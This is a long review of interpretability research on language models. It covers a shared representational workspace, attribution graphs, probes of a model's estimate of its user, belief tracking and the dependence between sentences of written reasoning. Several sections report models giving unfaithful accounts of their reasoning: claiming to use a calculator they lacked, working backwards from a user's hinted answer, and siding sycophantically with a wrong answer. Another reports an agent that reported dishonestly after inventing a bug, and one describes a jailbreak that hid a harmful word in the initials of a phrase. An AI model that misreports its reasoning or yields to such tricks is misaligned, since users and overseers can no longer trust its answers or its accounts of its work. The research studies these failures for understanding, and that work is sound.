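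A larger test used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. In most of the failures, the original concept was already weak in the J-space before the swap. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words do not match how it represents them.

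The country results are good evidence of a shared format, but they don't show that the model keeps a single shared copy. Anthropic argues that if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. But the researchers applied the swap at every token position and across a band of layers, so it would have changed several copies at once if they all used the same direction.

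Swaps also worked on concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On the question about the web-spinning animal, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept gave the answer implied by the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the direction for "ant" does not seem to work by also encoding "6".

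The same procedure changed results in two other kinds of task. When Sonnet 4.5 gave the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English words "big" and "bigger" were in the J-space. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long". In a rhyming couplet, replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The circuits that translate an answer and those that lead up to a rhyme therefore respond to the same kind of direction as the circuits that recall facts.

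One concept can serve opposite purposes. The model was given a sentence about croissants and the Louvre and asked to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the direction for the implied country from the early J-space layers hardly affected the first task, but it made the model about five times as likely to wrongly name that country in the second. The model evidently uses the early representation of France to avoid saying "France" in the second task. Removing the same direction from later layers made the model less likely to name the implied country in both tasks.

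### Whether the J-space component does the work

Most of a concept's representation lies outside the J-space, so swapping that part might work just as well. The researchers estimated each concept's full representation without using the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts about the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split the result into its J-space component and the remainder, and ran the swap with each. In the naming task, the model chose an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it.

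| What the researchers swapped | Naming: new item among top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component mattered much more for these tasks than the rest of the concept's representation, although it accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance in the naming task and 10–15% in the two-step questions. The remainder had some effect on the two-step questions, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the new concept into the J-space.

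Gurnee and colleagues used training to test the link between what a model can say and how it acts. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. An automated grader scored dishonesty from 0 to 1. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the J-space directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22. Removing them had no effect on the untrained model's score. In a second test of honesty, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement, so the chosen directions do not account for all of it.

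### Values and operations in a calculation

Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, 21 reaches the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. To check this order, the researchers replaced each value with average activity from other sums, one layer at a time. Replacing 21 or 42 changed the answer only around the layer where that value had reached the top.

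In Sonnet 4.5, they used the J-space to draw an attribution graph of the same calculation and tested it with swaps:

| Swap | New answer favoured | Calculation it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 for 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

The number 63 leads to different answers depending on which value it replaces, so later circuits do not simply output whatever number they read. Timing may keep the steps separate. A number that replaces 21 still has to be doubled, while one that replaces 42 only needs 7 added. The third swap shows that the J-space can hold an operation as well as a value, and that changing the operation changes what the model does with the 21.

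However, the J-space contains only part of the calculation. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model does the first addition elsewhere and writes only the result in the shared format. In this graph, most of the influence on the output also passed through parts of the residual stream outside the J-space.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

A model may not need a common format for tasks that appear often in training, because training can build direct links for them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed the question. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish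 when asked to, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

The word "Spanish" was about equally common in the readout for all of these tasks, even those in which swapping it had no effect.

In another experiment, the information entered the J-space only when the task required it. To continue text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track line length. While it did so, the J-space contained no numbers, and swapping numbers did not affect where the line ended. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and a swap from the forties to the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S". The pattern held across 11 passages. The model can evidently pass a result through a direct link for a familiar task and write it in the shared format when another task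 needs it.

The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position in a band of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-space directions, except those for words that the model was already likely to output next. The widest band reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, but predictions of ordinary text changed much less. The effects on other tasks were:

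| Little or no effect, even with the widest band | Fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions without answer options |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising |
| Judging sentiment | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Completing analogies |
| Finding the odd one out | Writing a sonnet |

The results for simple recall are mixed. Anthropic's summary lists it among the abilities that do not involve the J-space, and the multiple-choice results support this. But the model did much worse when it had to produce the answer to a trivia question. The country swap also changed the model's answer about the capital of France, which takes only a single step to recall. A division between choosing from material in the prompt and producing new content fits these results better than one between recall and reasoning.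 Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space.

Writing out the steps made the model less dependent on the J-space. On school mathematics problems, suppressing the J-space harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Writing out the steps may help with two-step questions in a similar way.

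### How widely the directions connect

If many circuits use the J-space, its directions should have unusually strong connections to the network's weights. For a direction $v$ at one layer, the researchers measured how strongly the next MLP responds:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(v) \rVert}{\text{median of } \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(u) \rVert \text{ over random directions } u}.$$

In the middle layers, the gain rose to roughly 10 for J-space directions but stayed near 1 for the directions in which single neurons write. Anthropic's summary gives a factor of about 100 for connections in some parts of the network, presumably from a different measure.

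Some of this gain is expected, because the lens selects directions for their effect on later layers. The connections to earlier layers are more informative, since the definition does not guarantee them. Gurnee and colleagues took features from a sparse autoencoder and grouped them by how closely they matched a few J-space directions. Neurons' output weights tended to align best with the features that matched most closely. So did their input weights, with up to 42% of neurons in a layer aligning best with the top group and 6% with the bottom one, compared with about 17% per group by chance. Reading was most common in the early part of the J-space's range and writing in the later part.

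Attention heads carry J-space content between positions. The researchers removed the 1% of heads in these layers that copied J-space directions most strongly and accurately. At the most affected layers, only 67% of the top 25 words in the readout stayed there, compared with 86% when they removed the same number of random heads. The model's preferred next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

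The heads mattered much more when the model had to use J-space content from an earlier position. In one test, the researchers added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the user's message, then had it report any implanted thought. Removing the heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not reduce it.

### Layers and capacity

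The J-space holds useful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. Before that, the readout is mostly noise. After it, the readout mainly shows the next token. A separate experiment supports the first boundary without relying on the lens. The researchers replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A.$$

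In early layers, the model's activity changed gradually as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as $\alpha$ changed. Later circuits therefore usually receive a definite country instead of a blend.

About 25 J-space directions are active at a typical position, but many of them represent aspects of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words so far were present at any comma across all layers combined, and one or two in a single layer. When all the words were animals, the readout soon contained nearly the whole list, including animals that had not yet appeared. The model seems to represent the category through many of its members. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

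Different kinds of content also compete for space. The researchers had the model copy a sentence while thinking about two other things. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, shared a token position about as often as expected by chance. A concept and the answer to a sum rarely did. When one was present, the other was present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance. The answer to the sum appeared at some position in the sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model was thinking only about the sum.

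These limits apply to each position separately. Attention can retrieve what the model represented at earlier positions, so a long answer can use far more than six ideas.

### Commentaries and open problems

Before publication, Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that the study draws on. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark and agree that the J-space makes information available for flexible use, but they also point out important differences from the brain.

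In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly and in competition with other information. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache wrote that the study by Gurnee and colleagues had not shown this in a neural network, and they proposed tests with ambiguous inputs and simultaneous tasks. Gurnee and colleagues then added both kinds of experiment. Dehaene and Naccache accept the results as signs of limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

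Brains also differ in having loops between areas, which can keep a thought active and send it back to the areas that produced it. A transformer has no such loops within a forward pass, so a result in the J-space can reach only later layers and later positions. This restriction may explain some of the failures on two-step questions.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) also includes a comment by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. According to the collection's introduction, Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Anthropic has released code for the lens and a public demonstration on open models.

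Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate. It has directions only for single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". They built an extension that learns a direction for a whole word from passages in which that word comes next. With it, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about a composer's nationality and change the answer from Russian to German. But the extension sometimes showed the final answer too early instead of the intermediate step.

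A list of active words also leaves out how the words relate. If "Earth", "Sun" and "orbit" are all present, the readout does not show which body orbits the other. The model must represent such relations somehow, but Gurnee and colleagues have not established whether it does so within the J-space or outside it.

They have also not identified the mechanism that brings a result into the J-space when a task needs it. In the line-length experiment, the question determined whether the number appeared there, so some part of the network must connect what the task requires to the circuit that keeps the count. A common format removes the need for a separate link between every pair of circuits, but the model still has to select which results to share and which operation to apply to them.

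## Writing an explanation: recall, cause, order and audience together

A language model asked to explain the seasons to a ten-year-old might begin: "The Earth leans to one side, like a spinning top. In summer our half leans towards the sun, so the sun climbs higher and stays up longer." The table divides this work into four jobs and lists the closest evidence for each from inside a model.

| Job | Closest internal evidence | Models |
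|---|---|---|
| Recall that the Earth's axis is tilted | Circuits that recall a fact or chain two facts | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3 and others |
| Link the tilt to a higher sun and longer days | A path from symptoms, through an unstated diagnosis, to another symptom | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Put the points in order | Circuits that respond to words such as "so" and "but"; dependence between sentences of written reasoning | GPT-2 medium; a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters |
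| Suit a ten-year-old | Estimates of a user's age or education; circuits that track what a character believes | Llama 2 13B and several models of similar size or smaller; Llama 3 70B and two others |

No model appears in all four rows, so nobody can yet assemble the pieces for a single network.

The division is also only a hypothesis about the model. It follows the way a person would describe the task, and Claude's use of parallel paths for addition suggests that a model may divide a task differently. Children's books explain the seasons repeatedly, often with the same lamp and globe, so a model could have learned the tilt, the simple wording and the comparison as one pattern, with no separate step for the audience. If the jobs are separate, researchers should be able to change one and keep the rest, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they exchanged "small" for "hot" and still got an opposite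 in the right language. Replacing the ten-year-old with a physics student should then change the wording but keep the tilt as the cause.

### From symptoms to an unstated diagnosis

An explanation of the seasons has to move from a cause to effects that the question never mentions. Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar step in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a medical case. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are mildly elevated. The prompt then says that we can ask about only one other symptom, and stops just before naming it. The model's most likely answers are "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine).

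Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the prompt does not name. The graph contains this path:

1. Features for the pregnancy, the symptoms and the test results jointly activate features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure.
2. The same information activates features for a rival explanation, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.
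3. The preeclampsia features activate features for its other symptoms, including the two that the model is likely to name.

When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off too. The model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the second candidate diagnosis, much as "habit" replaced "rabbit" in the couplet. As in the question about Dallas, the model infers an unstated middle item, but here it does so from several clues of unequal weight.

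It is harder to say whether this counts as causal reasoning. The arrows in the graph describe influence between features, and they would look the same if the model had merely learned that certain medical terms occur together. A doctor would still read the path as going from effects back to a cause, then from that cause to another effect. Distinguishing causal reasoning from learned association would take a case where something is associated with an effect but doesn't cause it. For example, ice cream and a high sun both go with summer, but only the sun explains the heat.

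In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, a man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model proposes asking about chest pain. The graph contains features for heart failure, which receive input from the swollen ankles and the breathlessness. It also contains features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the heart's blood supply, but these receive only weak input from any of the listed symptoms. Asking about chest pain is a good way to distinguish the two conditions, but the researchers could not tell whether the model chose the question for that reason. They found that the model generally uses many rules of thumb in parallel, some medically sounder than others.

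After answering "visual disturbances", the model justified its answer by writing that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances were a warning sign. This explanation matches the path in the graph. However, the graph only explains the choice of symptom, and each word of the justification would need a separate graph.

### Linking one clause to the next

The order of an explanation depends partly on small words such as "because", "so" and "but". Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, looked for the circuits in GPT-2 medium that respond to these words. Each of their prompts contains two possible endings, and the model has to complete a sentence with one of them. "Bob is hungry, so" should lead to "he goes to the canteen", and "Bob is hungry, but" to "the canteen is closed".

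Only the linking word differs between the two versions, so patching can isolate the connections that depend on it. Testing every connection separately would take too long. Miao and Kan therefore estimated the effect of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ with a gradient:

$$g(u \to v) \approx \big(z_u^{\text{so}} - z_u^{\text{but}}\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L.$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in each version, $L$ is the model's preference for one ending over the other in the "but" version, and $\nabla_v L$ is the sensitivity of that preference to a small change at $v$. They averaged the estimates over examples of one relation, such as result or contrast, and kept the strongest connections.

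Across 13 relations, about 200 connections were enough to restore roughly 90% of the full model's preference, while the same number of random connections restored almost none of it. For comparison, Miao and Kan also tested the name-completion circuit from GPT-2, which restored about 50%. They conclude that linking clauses takes skills beyond ordinary next-word prediction. The name-completion circuit works by selecting something from the prompt and copying it, so its partial success suggests that a fair part of this task consists of doing the same.

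Circuits found with examples from one theory of discourse worked well on examples from two others, so they probably do not depend on one set of labels. But GPT-2 medium needed fine-tuning to do the task, and even then it was right only about 80% of the time. The prompt also supplies the linking word and both endings, whereas in the seasons answer the model has to put the tilt before the long days and choose "so" to link them. There is little evidence about longer texts, such as the stories that Jung and colleagues studied.

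### An estimate of the user's age and education

The words "ten-year-old" should affect almost every sentence of the answer, so the model needs some lasting record of the audience. Much of the relevant research is about the model's estimate of its user.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user played a child under 13, an adolescent, an adult or an older adult. Other sets varied attributes such as the user's education. They trained two linear probes for each attribute. The reading probe used the model's activity at the end of an added phrase, "I think the age of this user is". The control probe used the activity at the end of the user's own message, just before the reply.

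To change the estimate, they took a probe's direction $v$ and added a multiple of it, $x + 8v$ for the control probe, in ten middle layers at every step of the reply. GPT-4 then compared pairs of replies to the same question and tried to tell which one the researchers had produced for which user:

| Probe | Age, read correctly | Age, changed successfully | Education, read correctly | Education, changed successfully |
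|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 98% | 90% | 96% | 87% |
| Control | 96% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The probe that reads the estimate slightly better changes replies less reliably, another sign that later circuits do not necessarily use a direction just because a probe can read it. Each success rate is based on 30 questions. The age test compared adolescents with older adults, so it does not show that pushing the model towards "child" makes an explanation simpler.

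The model's estimate of the user can affect facts as well as tone. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the model listed both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues changed the estimate to a low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights. In the seasons request, recalling the facts and adapting them to the audience may therefore not be separate processes. A model that adjusts its explanation for a child could leave out the Earth's tilt or replace it with a simpler but false cause.

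A model must also keep its record of the audience throughout a long conversation. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who stated their age group and then talked about neutral topics for six rounds. At the end, the stated group was still the most likely completion of "the age of this user is" in about 90% of conversations for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Probe results were more mixed, with accuracy staying above 90% in Llama 3.1 8B but falling to 67% for age in OLMo 2 7B. When users did not state their identity explicitly, the models inferred it from stereotyped food, hobbies and character traits. For some groups, these inferences overrode what the user had said, until the researchers used a probe to shift the model's estimate back towards the stated identity.

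Probes trained on explicit statements may mostly detect the statement. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such probes and tested them on natural conversations, where the probes' scores dropped from about 0.98 to about 0.4 (1 is perfect).

Holmov and colleagues' own method starts from what the model infers. It asks the model multiple-choice questions about the user of a real conversation and records the probabilities of the answers. It then compresses the model's activity at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers and adds them to a second copy of the same model, which sees only the question:

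$$v_{\text{user}} = A\,h_{\text{conversation}}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{question}} + B\,v_{\text{user}}.$$

Training adjusts only the matrices $A$ and $B$, until the second copy gives the same probabilities as the first. The second copy can get information about the user only through those 128 numbers.

The researchers then used $B$ to push the estimate from one value to another for 13 attributes, including education. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 21% for a direction taken from the uncompressed activity and 13% for a random one. The advantage was smaller in the other two models. The push also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes, so lowering a model's estimate of a user's education may also change its estimate of their income or gender.

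In the seasons request, however, the ten-year-old is probably not the user. A parent or teacher may be asking on the child's behalf, and the model would have to distinguish the user from the child.

### What one person knows and another does not

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how models keep people's knowledge apart in short stories. Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if that character could not have seen it. Their models were Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The steps, with layers for Llama 3 70B, are these:

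1. The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. The labels for characters and containers take effect in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the labels of the character and the container together with the label of the drink (layers 33 to 38).
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model brings their labels to the last token. Attention matches them with the stored copies and retrieves the drink's label, "second".
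4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses "second" to find the second drink and copies "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model puts one copy of a label beside information that may be useful later and another copy where that information will be used. The match between the two copies lets an attention head fetch the information. Tang and colleagues' tiny model matched colours by position in a similar way, but the models here are thousands of times larger.

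The best test took activity from a second story, in which the characters and containers came in the opposite order and the drinks were new. The right answer to the second story was tea, the first drink in it. When the researchers copied the vector at the last token from layers after 56, the model answered "tea" to the original question. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". Beer was the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either story, so those layers must have carried the label "first" rather than the name of a drink. The result held in all 80 cases.

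If the story adds that Bob can see Carla, he should know about the coffee. The model first marks the sentence that describes who can see whom. Changing that sentence's vectors from "cannot see" to "can see" in layers 10 to 23 altered the answer, as did changing the vectors at the question after layer 31. In the layers between, the researchers had to change both together to alter the answer, as one would expect if a label in one has to match a label in the other. They could not establish exactly what this lookback retrieves.

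Lookbacks suggest one way a model could record how things relate, which the list of words in the J-space leaves out. In "the Earth orbits the sun", two labels could mark which body orbits and which is orbited. But the stories in the lookback experiments follow a fixed template, and everything a character knows comes from the prompt. A model has to learn what a ten-year-old knows about orbits from training, and these experiments don't cover that.

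### Circuits that combine through the text

In a longer answer, circuits can also combine through the text, because every later forward pass can use a phrase such as "leans to one side", regardless of which circuit produced it.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to combine letters into a word internally and did so only by writing the word out. The user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a nonsense phrase, then asked the model to put the letters together and immediately explain how to make one. The model wrote "BOMB", started to comply, and stopped at the next sentence with "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions".

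In the graph for "BOMB", separate paths pick out the letters and promote them in the output. The paths never combine into an internal representation of the whole word, so the model has no concept of a bomb to react to until the word is in the text. Even then it does not refuse, because the features that join the topic to a request for instructions become active only after the model has written "To make a bomb". Those features activate features for harmful requests, which combine with features for the start of a new sentence to produce "However".

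To test this, the researchers activated one of the "make a bomb" features earlier, at the word "BOMB", at ten times the strength it later reached. The model could then refuse immediately. More general bomb features did not make refusal the most likely response at any strength they tried. The model evidently needed to connect the bomb with the request, which it did by writing both in one phrase and then reading that phrase.

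This makes a long answer much harder to trace than a single word. An attribution graph explains one token and takes all the earlier text as given, including what the model wrote. A graph for "longer" in the seasons answer might lead back to "leans", but a second graph would have to explain why the model wrote "leans". An answer of 200 tokens needs 200 graphs, and the earlier token might influence the later one in any of its $200 \times 199 / 2 = 19{,}900$ pairs of tokens. Many of these links will be trivial, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those graphs usually covered a single token.

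### Which sentences later ones depend on

Treating sentences as the units makes the problem smaller, because an answer of ten sentences has only 45 pairs. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues took this approach in *Thought Anchors* (2025) with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model sometimes solves and examined one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

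They measured dependence in three ways. The first rewrites the text from a given sentence onward. The model continues 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it, and the researchers keep only those of the second set that begin with something different in meaning. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the resulting final answers:

$$\text{importance} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p_{\text{without}} \,\big\|\, p_{\text{with}}\,\big] = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}.$$

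Suppose the model gives the right answer 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The importance is $0.4\ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6\ln(0.6/0.2)$, or about 0.38. If the sentence made no difference, the importance would be 0.

By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt mattered more than sentences that recall a fact or do a calculation. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer, gave the most weight to calculations. It misses the influence of a sentence that makes a later calculation almost inevitable, because the forced answer changes only when the calculation appears.

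The second measure is based on attention. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and these tend to be the same from head to head. Plans, doubts and checks received most of this attention. The third measure is how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence when all attention to one sentence is blocked, which comes closer to a map of direct links between sentences. It correlated only weakly with the first measure, averaging 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences less than five apart.

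One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first works towards 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the number's leading zero does not count. Bogdan and colleagues regenerated the reasoning from successive points and found that the chance of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. The model gets 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, then identifies the conflict with 20, checks its arithmetic and explains the leading zero. By blocking attention, the researchers found links from the sentence about rechecking 20 to the one identifying the conflict, and from both to the resolution more than 20 sentences later. They tentatively call this pattern a circuit in the written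 reasoning.

Later work casts doubt on such maps. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) labelled how each step of a written solution builds on earlier ones. They labelled 31 solutions by hand and 1,260 with language models. They tried to predict these links with the attention-blocking measure, using solutions to competition problems written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The measure did better than chance but not significantly better than picking the nearest earlier steps. Either it mostly reflects distance, or the model does not use its text as a reader would suppose. The comparison does not show which, and most of the reference labels came from an imperfect automatic method.

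Lee and colleagues also found that 80% of the mistaken steps in reasoning models' solutions had no link to the final answer. A sentence can therefore be available to every later pass without contributing to the result.

*Thought Anchors* comes close to tracing a whole text, but the text is a mathematical solution with one final answer to measure. An explanation for a child has no such answer, though a variant of the first measure might still work, by calculating how much a sentence raises the probability that a sentence with a particular meaning appears later. If "the sun stays up longer" followed in 70 of 100 continuations that mentioned the tilt and in 30 of 100 that did not, the effect would be 0.4. This would measure how much one part of an explanation depends on another, but it would not identify the circuits responsible.

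### Explaining a subject and explaining oneself

A good explanation of the seasons has to be true of the Earth, but it doesn't have to describe how the model produced it. When a model explains its own work, the explanation has to match what the model did.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph for "95" in that conversation and found the same features as in the bare sum, so the model had not switched to the school method. Its reply would be correct as a lesson for a child, but it is a false account of how the model added the numbers. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped its circuit for adding without requiring the model to describe that circuit.

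Reasoning written before an answer can mislead too. The same researchers compared three cases:

| Task | What the model wrote | What the graph contained |
|---|---|---|
| Find the square root of 0.64 | A calculation leading to the answer | A path that computes the square root of 64 |
| Find the cosine of 23,423 | A claim to have used a calculator, which it did not have | No sign of a calculation |
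| The same cosine, after the user suggests a final answer of 4 | A calculation that ends at 4 | A path that works backwards from 4 |

In the third case, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5. Features for the suggested answer, 4, and for dividing by 5 led to 0.8, so the model wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine, and multiplying by 5 then gave 4. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written calculation to reach the new answer. In the square-root task, a wrong suggestion made the model hesitate, but it still computed the root of 64 as 8.

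The second case is weaker because the graph could have missed a calculation. The interventions support the third, although the graph does not show why the model attended to the suggestion.

Working backwards can be a sound way to reason. The model did it to reach "rabbit", and anyone who explains the seasons starts from the known result and looks for its cause. The model's written working for the cosine is misleading because it presents 0.8 as a step towards the answer, although the model derived 0.8 from the answer.

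Two studies of reasoning models suggest how a user's hint spreads through the text. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compares solutions in which a model sided with a user's wrong answer with solutions in which it reasoned correctly. The conclusion strongly depended on at least one sentence in 87% of the sycophantic solutions and 13% of the correct ones. In the sycophantic solutions, these key sentences were most common 5% to 15% of the way through, and the word "user" was ten times as frequent in them as in the key sentences of correct solutions.

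*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a more gradual influence. It studies hints that change the model's answer but never appear in the written reasoning. These hints shift many sentences slightly, and the effects accumulate. The findings may concern different situations, since a model that openly refers to the user's suggestion can commit itself in one sentence. *Thought Branches* also reports that the influence persists after the researchers delete the hint from the prompt, because the sentences already written are enough to keep the model moving toward the same answer.

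## Whether the parts add up to the whole

Removing a network's components one at a time can mislead researchers about what the components do together, because one component can compensate for the loss of another. Something similar happens when a researcher deletes a user's hint only after it has shaped several sentences of the model's response. Those sentences make up for the loss, so the hint seems hardly to have mattered.

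### Costs that do not add up

Let $E(A)$ be the drop in a model's score when a researcher removes component $A$, and $E(A,B)$ the drop on removing both $A$ and $B$. The interaction effect is

$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B).$$

Suppose that a model prefers the right answer by 5 logits, and that $A$ and $B$ back each other up:

| Components removed | Lead of the right answer | Cost of the removal |
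|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| A | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 1 | 4 |

The interaction is 4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 3.6. The two separate effects add up to 0.4, a tenth of what the model actually loses.

In a chain, the interaction has the opposite sign. Suppose one component gets from Dallas to Texas, another gets from Texas to Austin, and the model has no shortcut. Removing either one might lower the logit for Austin by 4. Removing both also lowers it by 4, because removing one already breaks the chain. The interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4, and adding the separate drops gives twice the actual drop. The separate drops add up to the combined drop only if the interaction is zero, as when two components each contribute their own share to the same logit.

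The size of an interaction also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and two components each add 3 logits in favour of the right one. Removing either component lowers the right word's lead by 3 logits, and removing both lowers it by 6, so there is no interaction in logits. The probability of the right word, however, falls from 99.8% to 95.3% without one component and to 50% without both. Measured this way, the interaction is about 41 percentage points, even though neither component backs up the other.

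Testing every pair of attention heads takes a lot of computation, and testing pairs may not be enough. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. If three heads all back one another up, removing any two may still barely affect the model's performance.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in 2022. When they disabled the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over. McGrath and colleagues also described backup behaviour in language models in 2023, and researchers now often call it self-repair.

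In self-repair, the backup $B$ changes its output when $A$ is removed. A researcher can distinguish this from ordinary redundancy by measuring what $B$ writes to the residual stream before and after removing $A$. $B$ is compensating if it writes more of the answer once $A$ is gone, but if it writes the same as before, it was already supplying nearly enough by itself.

More recent work also suggests that large models are hard to damage by changing only one part. Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026) found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Che and Li's results for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this. Installing the signal for an unknown entity had nearly its full natural effect, while removing it had very little effect.

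A small effect from a single removal is weak evidence that a component does not matter, or that two circuits are independent. If a researcher removes the circuit for one task and the model can still do another, the second task may never have used that circuit, or the model may have switched to a backup.

### Different circuits from one mechanism

Automatic searches for circuits have the same weakness. ACDC, a common method, repeatedly removes the connections whose removal has the smallest effect on the output. Suppose it tests the two components in the table with a cut-off of 0.5. If it tests $A$ first, it removes $A$, because the effect is only 0.2. Removing $B$ would then have a further effect of 3.8, so it keeps $B$. If it tests $B$ first, it removes $B$ and keeps $A$. The two searches return different circuits for the same mechanism.

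Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for such cases in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy from a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should output D. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training text, and added a control set of tokens sampled by frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five sets in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

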